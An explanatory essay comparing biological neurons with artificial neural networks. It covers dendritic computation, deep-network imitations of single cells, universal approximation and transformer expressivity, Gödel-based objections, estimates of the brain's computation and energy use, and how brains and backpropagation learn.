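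A branch of a dendrite can do some computing before the cell body receives anything. *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and AI, describes how inputs with the right placement and timing can set off a dendritic spike, a local voltage surge larger than the sum of the separate inputs. Until fairly recently, many researchers thought that dendrites did little more than filter and add up their inputs.

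Even multi-compartment models usually leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, which alter how a cell responds to its other inputs. They also leave out glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate the chemistry around synapses, and changes in gene expression, which affect the channels a cell makes. Many of these processes take seconds to days. They may matter a great deal for learning and for states such as sleep, but less for how a cell turns the last tenth of a second of input into spikes.

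### A problem that one unit cannot solve

A neuron that computes exclusive or (XOR) responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that the first artificial neural networks, called perceptrons, could compute AND, OR and NOT but not XOR.

To see why, suppose that a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ does compute XOR. Then four things must be true:

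- It is silent without input, so *θ* > 0.
- It fires for the first input alone, so *w*₁ ≥ *θ*.
- It fires for the second input alone, so *w*₂ ≥ *θ*.
- It is silent when both are active, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is greater than *θ*, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work. The same is true of any point neuron whose output never falls as its summed input rises, and that includes the units in most artificial networks.

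A second layer solves the problem. Hidden unit A fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, and hidden unit B fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 2. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and fires if the weighted total is at least 1.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that a single human dendrite could do the same job. They used brain slices from patients who had surgery, mainly for epilepsy but sometimes for tumours (*Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*). Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count these recordings among the first from the dendrites of human cortical neurons.

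Gidon and colleagues recorded from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in layers 2 and 3. Shapira and colleagues explain that the dendrites produced a previously unknown kind of calcium spike, which was largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. One active input pathway can therefore trigger a large spike, but activating a second at the same time makes the spike smaller.

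The recordings showed that the unusual spike occurs, and the XOR result came from a multi-compartment model the team built to include it. In that model, the cell body behaved like an OR gate and some of the other branches like AND gates. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* also reports simulations of a dendrite with and without these calcium channels. Without them, the voltage rose and then levelled off as more synapses became active. With them, the response no longer rose steadily. These results show that such a branch can compute XOR under suitable conditions, but not that people's brains use it to do so.

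A single unit can compute XOR if its response falls when the input gets too strong, and an engineer could build in that response without modelling a dendrite. With both weights set to 1, for example, a unit that fires only when its sum is at least 1 and less than 2 computes XOR. Engineers have little need for such a unit, because three ordinary ones can compute XOR together.

### How large a network one cell is worth

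XOR is only one function of two inputs, and a cortical neuron has thousands. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Bartlett Mel and a colleague compared a whole pyramidal neuron, in the form of a detailed computer model, with a small artificial network. Their idea corresponds to the formula

*y* = *g*( Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *s*( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ ) )

Each branch *j* adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function *s*. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs, weighted by *a*ⱼ, and applies another nonlinear function, *g*. This is an artificial network with one hidden layer, whose units stand for branches. In *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023) summarise the finding as showing that at least two layers of units are needed, counting the output. The network predicted average firing rates and ignored the timing of individual spikes.

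Researchers still dispute how independent the branches are in a living animal. Makarov and colleagues report that early simulations and experiments on brain slices suggested the branches were highly independent, but recent recordings from living animals found that isolated events in single branches were much rarer than expected. One modelling study concluded that a pyramidal neuron has far fewer working subunits than branches.

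In 2021 Beniaguev, with Idan Segev and Michael London, tried to predict the individual spikes of a simulated neuron to the millisecond. The simulation was a multi-compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a dozen types of ion channel in its dendrites. (Patel and colleagues mistakenly call the cell human.) The team fed it random input equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active about once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active about four times a second. They simulated more than 200 hours of activity, in which the cell spiked about once a second on average.

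They then trained artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would spike. The networks that worked were temporal convolutional networks, which keep no memory between predictions and compute each one from a window of recent input. As a check, they first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, for which a single hidden unit was enough. The first network that fitted the layer 5 cell well had seven hidden layers of 128 units each and used a 153-millisecond window of input.

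The network was judged by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it would give a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. The seven-layer network reached 0.991, a close but not exact fit. The cell is silent for about 999 milliseconds in every 1,000, so for each spike, about nine silent milliseconds per second still get a higher score on average. The network also handled clustered and synchronised inputs unlike any in its training data.

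To find out how many layers a network needed to match the cell, the team trained 137 networks of various sizes on two versions of it and counted an AUC of at least 0.991 as a good match. The networks that matched the intact cell had five to eight layers. One hidden layer was enough to match the version without NMDA receptors. The team had raised the input rates in that version so that the cell still spiked about as often.

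NMDA receptors are channels at synapses that let through much current only when the chemical signal glutamate arrives and the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on its neighbours' activity, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. Beniaguev and colleagues also studied nine such synapses on a single branch of a mouse neuron. A network with only four hidden units reproduced the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the four units responded to inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so even a short stretch of dendrite can detect a sequence.

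All these networks imitated a simulated cell, so the results can be no more accurate than the simulation. Beniaguev and colleagues also called their network size an upper bound, since there might be a smaller network that they had not found in training, though they suspected it would not be much smaller.

### Human and rat cells

The same method can compare cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained a network of fixed size, with three layers, on models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the cell to be. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the team shares its trained networks, gives a formula for the complexity index that simplifies to

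index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. In the 2024 preprint, the human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore misranked about twice as many pairs of moments for a typical human cell as for a typical rat cell, which is a clear difference but hardly makes human neurons exceptional.

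These three-layer networks also exceeded the threshold score that had required five to eight layers in 2021. The cell models and inputs differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the number of layers needed depends a good deal on the set-up.

The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation between cells. In layers 2 and 3, a pyramidal neuron's dendrites have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Synapses also mattered, because human NMDA receptors are denser and respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Shapira and colleagues cite a related simulation in which a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared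 with 14 in a rat cell.

The work appeared in a journal in July 2026. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) suggested that the work might inspire AI built from units that are "computationally deep and powerful". But humans also have far more neurons than rats, connected differently, so comparing single cells cannot show how much of human intelligence comes from more complex neurons.

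### A much smaller match

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the 2021 network was so large because its architecture was poorly suited to the task. A real neuron carries traces of its recent past in its voltages and chemical concentrations. A temporal convolutional network doesn't, so every millisecond it has to work out the cell's state again from 153 milliseconds of raw input.

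The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a set of memory units whose values fade at rates that training can adjust. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the latest inputs and the current memories to compute how the memories should change. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the spike prediction. A second version first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they lay on the same branch, which makes the small network much smaller.

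Spieler and colleagues trained both versions and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design that also has memory, on the same simulated rat cell. The table shows how many adjustable parameters each network needed to pass the 0.991 threshold.

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network (2021) | About 10 million |
| LSTM | About 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | About 53,000 |
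| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 |

The branch version needed about 1,200 times fewer parameters than the 2021 network, and one variant passed with only 5,329. This reduction depends on knowing which inputs are neighbours on the cell, and the fit got worse when the team ignored that arrangement.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) gave an upper bound on the network depth needed to imitate a neuron, as Beniaguev and colleagues said. The ELM neuron shows that this bound was far from tight, because much of the depth came from using a network without memory. The 2021 result therefore doesn't mean that one neuron equals a deep network, as the paper's title might suggest.

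A more modest version of the headline survives, which is that a single ordinary unit can't match the simulated cell. Spieler and colleagues found that a good match took between 10 and 20 memory units, and that removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. The cell had 1,278 input channels, so an ordinary unit with the same inputs would have 1,279 parameters, one weight for each input plus a bias. The ELM neuron has about as many parameters as six of these units, while the 2021 network has as many as nearly 8,000. Parameter count is only a rough guide to the computation needed, because the ELM neuron has to update its memories every millisecond, and estimates of the whole brain's computation have to include those updates.

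### What follows from a complicated cell

Networks of units may still be able to do what brains do, even though a neuron is more complicated than a unit. The experiments that revealed the rat cell's complexity also showed that networks of simple units could reproduce its behaviour closely. If it takes 50 units to replace one neuron, a network that copies a brain cell by cell needs 50 times as many units as the brain has neurons. Emulating a brain would therefore take much more computation, though a useful AI would not necessarily need more.

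A real neuron's complexity would rule out simple units only if replacing each cell took an impossibly large number of them. The fits to this type of cell are evidence against this, since better designs have lowered the estimate of how many units are needed.

A test by Jones and Kording shows how simple units can compete with a richer one. They modelled a dendrite as a tree in which every point takes two inputs. The 1,024 pixels of a picture feed 512 points, those feed 256, and so on down to one output. The tree had to distinguish 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This is easier than the usual task of telling all ten digits apart, although 3s and 5s were the pair that a simple linear classifier found hardest.

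In Jones and Kording's tests, branching neurons did better than a point neuron. The linear classifier that stood in for a point neuron got 87.5% right, a single dendritic tree got 92.2%, and 32 trees that all received the same picture and fed one cell body got 96.4%. But an ordinary network with two hidden units and one output unit did better than the single tree, getting 95.5% with almost the same number of parameters (2,050 to the tree's 2,047).

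The test is only a rough guide to real neurons. The links within the tree could have negative weights, unlike the electrical connections between parts of a real dendrite. Jones and Kording also did not consider the way they fed in the pixels biologically plausible.

Richer units may still be useful to engineers. Spieler and colleagues tested larger ELM neurons on a set of tasks with very long inputs. In the hardest task, a system receives a picture as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and has to decide whether a path connects two dots. The ELM neuron was right 77% of the time, while a standard transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, failed to learn the task. But Mega, a network that engineers designed for long sequences without imitating a neuron, was right 98% of the time.

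A better objection is that the imitation leaves out learning. The simulated rat cell had fixed synapses, so the networks that copied it learned how it responds at one stage of its life, but not how experience would change it. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning in a real neuron mainly alters its synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the imitating network. The deeper layers represent the cell's electrical properties, which change less, although individual branches can adapt too. A brain made of such neurons would therefore learn differently from an ordinary deep network, in which training adjusts every layer.

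Dendrites also affect which synapses change. In one leading account, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the calcium level around it, which depends on activity elsewhere on the branch. Beniaguev describes a simulation in which a nearby, well-timed inhibitory input protected an excitatory synapse from change. Neurons also make and drop connections. By Beniaguev's rough estimate, a cortical neuron has about 100,000 nerve fibres within reach, connects to about 10,000 of them and is strongly influenced by about 1,000. A model that copies the cell's responses doesn't include the process that selects these connections.

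Spieler and colleagues give a similar warning about their own model, which they trained with a form of backpropagation that real neurons are unlikely to use. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a living neuron learns. Even if simple units can imitate a neuron's responses, real neurons may still learn more from less experience.

Makarov and colleagues describe one way dendrites might help artificial networks, which often forget old skills while learning new ones. In a 2022 model by Willem Wybo and colleagues, NMDA spikes let a network learn several tasks by changing only its feedback connections, so the connections it had learned earlier stayed intact. But the spikes in that model just changed the slope and threshold of a function that many artificial units already use, which turns negative sums into zero. Engineers could therefore borrow the idea without modelling the dendrite.

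## What networks of simple units can compute, and how much computing that takes

Small networks of simple units can reproduce the responses of one complicated neuron, but general usefulness depends on what large networks can do. Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough units can approximate almost any function. The proofs put no limit on how many units that takes, so they don't settle whether a network small enough to build could reach human-level usefulness.

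### Universal approximation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one of the best-known versions. Let *f* be any continuous function of *n* inputs, each between 0 and 1. Let *σ* be any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very positive ones. Then for any error *ε* above zero, however small, there is a finite sum

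*G*(**x**) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *σ*(**w**ⱼ · **x** + *b*ⱼ)

that differs from *f*(**x**) by less than *ε* for every allowed **x**. Each *σ* term is one artificial neuron, so *G* is a network with a single hidden layer.

The case of one input shows why this works. If the weight is very large, *σ* jumps almost straight from 0 to 1, and subtracting one such jump from another leaves a narrow block. Blocks of different heights, placed side by side like the bars of a chart, can approximate any continuous curve, and narrower blocks approximate it more closely.

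In 1991, Kurt Hornik extended the result to any *σ* that is continuous, bounded and not constant, with inputs from any closed and bounded region. That still excludes the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, because it grows without limit. Leshno, Lin and colleagues covered that case in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993). They allowed *σ* to have jumps and showed that the approximation works if and only if *σ* is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding up cubics, for example, never gives anything more complicated than a cubic.

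None of these theorems guarantees a network of feasible size. If a network's weights take up *B* bits of memory, they have at most 2^*B* possible settings, so the network can compute at most 2^*B* different functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) different yes-or-no functions of *n* inputs that are each 0 or 1, so some of them need at least 2ⁿ bits of weights. With 100 inputs that is about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store.

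The theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and Leshno and colleagues state that their paper is not about learning. The theorems also guarantee nothing outside the region where the approximation holds. Universality isn't unique to neural networks, either. Cybenko points out that the result generalises approximation by Fourier series, which add up sine and cosine waves. Universality alone is therefore no reason to expect a system to manage a task such as checking a contract.

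The brain is better evidence that a network of feasible size exists. It produces all the abilities that make a person useful with about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so those abilities can't require 10³⁰ bits. If a modest number of simple units can also replace each neuron, the whole network would be large, but we can estimate its size.

### What a transformer does

Essentially all LLMs are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the design in full. In outline, it works like this:

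1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and adds numbers that encode its position.
2. In each layer, the network computes three new lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, which gives each of them a score for relevance.
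3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It adds the result to the token's own numbers. Steps 2 and 3 together make up attention.
4. Each token's numbers then pass through a small network of ordinary artificial neurons.
5. After the last layer, the final token's numbers determine a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again.

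To get the shares in step 3, the network raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, so it isn't quite built from simple units, which multiply their inputs by weights that stay fixed after training.

### One pass and many

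A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long its input. Complexity theorists have made this limit precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A yes-or-no problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

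The theorem applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass. The proof replaces each layer with a stack of gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input's length, using majority gates for the averaging. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit doesn't grow either.

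Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a similar problem about connected points as evidence of what transformers can't do directly. This is uncertain because, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems computers can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

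*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can overcome this limit with little extra depth. It can solve the route problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This could be enough because layers can join short routes into routes twice as long. If each doubling took two layers, 40 layers would cover a route of a million steps. Making the network wider instead would probably require an impractical number of units.

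Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes much of the limit without adding any layers. The network makes another pass for each new token, and each pass can use everything written so far. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that depth limits how many computations can follow one another in a single pass, but writing *T* steps allows about *T* computations in sequence. The table gives the main results for an input of length *n*.

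| Intermediate steps | Yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a number that grows like log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number proportional to *n* | All that a computer can solve in time proportional to *n*, and none that need more than time proportional to *n*² |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | All that any computer can solve |

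These results again assume a fixed number of layers and precision that grows with log *n*. The results in the middle two rows also assume idealised attention, which averages over only the tokens with the highest score.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes down each move and each symbol. To read the current square, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

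As with universal approximation, these theorems show that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) states that its positive results don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well, and suggests reinforcement learning as one way to improve this. Real models can take in only a limited amount of text, so they can't imitate a machine with endless tape, but physical computers and people have finite memory too.

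### Do minds exceed computation?

Transformers can match any computer, but they would still fall short of human minds if minds can do things that no computer can. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds do exceed computers, and the physicist Roger Penrose has defended a similar view since 1989. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Penrose as claiming that machines can never emulate some facets of human thinking.

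Lucas and Penrose rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It applies to any system that includes basic arithmetic, whose axioms a computer could list, and that is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. For any such system there is a true statement, G, that the system can't prove. A computer that proves theorems amounts to such a system. Lucas argued that people can see that G is true, and so can do something the computer can't.

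The standard reply is that people can see only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that too. To assert G outright, someone has to know that the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing this. Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computation, published a logical system in 1932 that two other logicians proved inconsistent three years later. A program that captured everything a mathematician can do would be far more complicated than Church's system, and the mathematician would have little hope of confirming that it was consistent.

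Kirkpatrick (2026) gives a newer version of this argument in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*. Kirkpatrick argues that mathematicians can invent stronger axioms when the old ones fall short, while computers stay within the logic of their design. The example is Kruskal's tree theorem, which implies that in any infinite list of finite branching diagrams, some diagram fits inside a later one. According to Kirkpatrick, computers use second-order arithmetic, which can't prove the theorem, while mathematicians prove it in set theory.

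The example doesn't work. Full second-order arithmetic proves Kruskal's theorem, although some weaker systems can't. More importantly, a computer's circuits don't determine which axioms its programs can use. Kirkpatrick accepts that a computer can check a proof in set theory. The same computer could therefore check every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until it found a proof of Kruskal's theorem. This would be absurdly slow, but Kirkpatrick claims that computers can't construct such proofs no matter how powerful they are.

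Kirkpatrick also cites work by Turing and Solomon Feferman on repeatedly extending a system of axioms. In 1962 Feferman showed that one way of doing this never reaches all the truths of arithmetic, but that a stronger kind of extension does if someone picks the right series of extensions. No program can pick the right series in general. This would put people ahead of computers only if people could do so, and nobody has shown that they can.

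If the objection from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would count equally against emulating a brain on a digital computer, because a simulation of every ion channel is still a program, just as an LLM is. Yet Kirkpatrick suggests in the same article that supercomputers may be able to emulate a human brain around 2040. Most useful work doesn't depend on this dispute, since a person can repair a program or plan a delivery route without settling any statement that computers can't.

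### Estimating the brain's computation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers do. Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three numbers:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 operations per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

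The firing rate looks low because spikes take a lot of energy. According to one analysis that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low figure of one operation per spike assumes that a spike just adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for how the current rises and fades, and for details that nobody has identified yet.

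A model must also calculate, perhaps a thousand times a second, whether each cell fires, even when no spikes arrive. For 10¹¹ neurons, this takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second with a simple spiking model, or about 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a single point on each cell.

Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, and put the chance that those tasks need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The minimum could be lower than these figures, because a machine might do the tasks more efficiently than a brain does. Carlsmith also stressed that the right software might be very hard to create.

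Using a deep network for every neuron would take about two million times as much computing as Carlsmith's central figure. The seven-layer network that first imitated a rat's cortical cell needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. For 10¹¹ cells, the total is 2 × 10²¹ operations per second.

But the later, smaller imitation of the same cell had only 8,104 parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the total for the brain falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even this is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs.

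The branches of a dendrite may not add much work either. Carlsmith compares a point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs with a cell that first adds them up in ten groups of 100. If an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten, the point neuron needs 1,010 operations and the branched cell 1,120. The branched cell can do more interesting things with about 11% more computation, although the increase is larger if the model has to update every branch even when no spikes arrive.

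Simulating a system can also take far more computation than the system itself can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane. Predicting one may take a supercomputer, but nobody could run a supercomputer's programs on a hurricane. Similarly, some of a neuron's complicated behaviour may contribute nothing to the brain's work.

Kirkpatrick reaches much higher numbers by counting molecules. Ten million proteins and ribosomes per cell, at 100 operations per second each, give 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Adding the lipids in cell membranes raises the total to 10²⁵. But for the lipid figure, Kirkpatrick assumes that each neuron has 2,000 square millimetres of membrane, which is 200 square kilometres for 10¹¹ cells. Since a membrane is about four millionths of a millimetre thick, that much would fill about 800 litres, and a human brain has a volume of less than two litres.

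Physics sets a rough limit on how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits, so the brain's work probably doesn't need the 2 × 10²¹ operations of the deep-network estimate, though Carlsmith doesn't regard arguments of this kind as airtight.

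A computer needs memory as well as processing power. Ten chips that cost about $10,000 each in 2020 could together perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. But storing one byte for every synapse takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 to 12,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise report that memory, and the speed at which chips can exchange data, now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

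### A lifetime of computation

These rates describe running a brain that has already learned. To compare a brain with the training of an AI model, one can multiply the rate by a young adult's age, roughly 10⁹ seconds (32 years). At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this gives about 10²⁴ operations.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 (2025). Leading models of 2026 may well have used more.

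| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low figure | 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Carlsmith's high figure | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 |
| Small imitation of every neuron | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| Deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4,000 times |

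By any estimate in Carlsmith's range, developers already use more computation to train one model than a brain performs in 32 years. So if such a model still can't do something that people learn to do, too little computation is not the obvious explanation. The cause might be its training method, data or design. If the deep-network estimate were right instead, training would still use thousands of times less computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime, and AI's abilities would be even more surprising.

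The comparison leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its starting point. It also treats all operations as equally useful, although a brain and a training run use theirs very differently.

### Energy

A brain running on 20 watts for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules (about 5,600 kilowatt-hours). If AI chips and their cooling deliver 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, which is roughly right for hardware of Grok 4's generation, training with 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 10¹⁵ joules. That is as much as 50,000 brains use in 32 years.

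That ratio makes AI look worse than it is, because a person's upbringing produces one worker while a trained model can serve millions of people at once. A brain also needs a body, which raises the human figure to about 100 watts, not counting the energy needed to grow food or heat an office.

Either a model or a brain can use less energy on a given task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 43 seconds. If a person would need several minutes to write the same answer, the model uses less energy. But an AI agent that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses as much energy as a brain does in 50 hours, so the brain is more efficient unless the same work would take a person longer than that.

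Some researchers hope to save energy by making artificial networks produce spikes, as brains do. Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, cites an analysis comparing these networks with ordinary ones that store numbers in few bits. The spiking networks used less energy only when fewer than 6.4% of the possible spikes occurred and the calculation took five to ten time steps. Ishikawa adds that a faithful copy of the brain might inherit its weaknesses, such as a small working memory.

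Efficiency mostly affects the price of AI, but a system can be too expensive to build. On the same hardware, 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 2 kilowatts of electricity, which costs 14 cents an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. The small imitation of every neuron would take 4 megawatts and cost $280 an hour, which few jobs would justify. Replacing one person with the deep-network version would take 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors.

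## How brains and language models learn

If an LLM learns something less well than a person does, the cause is probably its data, its design or the way it learns, rather than too little computation. Brains and LLMs both learn by changing the strength of connections, but they almost certainly determine those changes differently.

### Backpropagation with two weights

Gradient descent needs to know how fast the error changes with each weight. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, works this out from the output backwards. A network with one input *x*, one hidden unit *h* and one output *y* is enough to show how:

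*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*) and *y* = *w*₂*h*

Here *f* is the usual function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose *x* is 2, *w*₁ is 0.5, *w*₂ is 3 and the right answer is 2.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the output is 3 × 1 = 3, so the squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1.
2. Find how fast the error changes with the output: 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.
3. Find the rate for *w*₂. The output changes *h* times as fast as *w*₂, and *h* is 1, so the rate is 2 × 1 = 2.
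4. Pass the rate back to the hidden unit. The output changes *w*₂ times as fast as *h*, so the rate for *h* is 2 × 3 = 6.
5. Find the rate for *w*₁. The hidden unit changes *x* times as fast as *w*₁, so the rate is 6 × 2 = 12.
6. Move each weight against its rate. With a step size of 0.01, *w*₂ falls from 3 to 2.98 and *w*₁ from 0.5 to 0.38.

The output is now about 2.26, and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.07. In a deeper network, steps 4 and 5 repeat for every layer.

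### What neurons might do instead

Neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation, mainly because of step 4. The correction to *w*₁ depends on *w*₂, so the change in one synapse would have to depend on the strength of another, on a cell further along. Spikes travel down an axon in one direction, and nobody has found a signal that carries that strength back. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also separates the forward run from the correction, whereas brains receive new input all the time.

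A synapse does have access to the activity of the two cells it connects. Shankar and colleagues recount Donald Hebb's proposal that when one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo tested how the timing of spikes affects synapses between cultured rat neurons. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell spiked up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened if it spiked shortly afterwards.

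A purely local rule picks up patterns, but it gets no information about whether the animal's behaviour was good. Dopamine could supply that information. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues stimulated individual synapses on mouse neurons and released dopamine after various delays. The synapses grew only if the dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the stimulation. But a single reward signal sent to millions of synapses carries little information about which of them helped.

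The brain may instead send back approximate errors. In the example above, suppose step 4 used a fixed random number, such as 1, in place of *w*₂. The rate for *w*₁ would be 4 instead of 12, which would still move *w*₁ in the right direction. A negative number would at first move it in the wrong direction. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that larger networks can learn with random feedback anyway, because their forward weights gradually come to agree with it. Two years later, a team that included Lillicrap and Hinton found that this method and several similar ones did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a hard image-recognition test. Versions in which the feedback connections also learn have since come much closer to backpropagation's results.

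In predictive coding, each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the errors travel upwards. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation using only information available at each synapse. Some evidence for the error signals comes from mice running through a virtual scene. Georg Keller and colleagues found that some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly when the scene stopped moving while the mouse kept running. The experiment shows that these cells respond to a failed prediction, but not that their response trains any synapses.

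Predictive coding might also protect old knowledge. Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues (2024) describe a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections from sight that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less. In their model, the cells first settle into the pattern of activity that fits what happened, and the weights change only afterwards, so the bear expects the sound less but still expects the smell.

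Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues found the most direct evidence that neurons receive individual error signals. They let mice control a picture with two groups of four or five neurons. More activity in one group turned the picture towards a rewarded position, and more activity in the other turned it away. Signals in the cells' outer dendrites carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs in the two groups. So cortical cells seem to receive signals more specific than a general reward signal, although the experiment doesn't show how such signals could pass through many layers.

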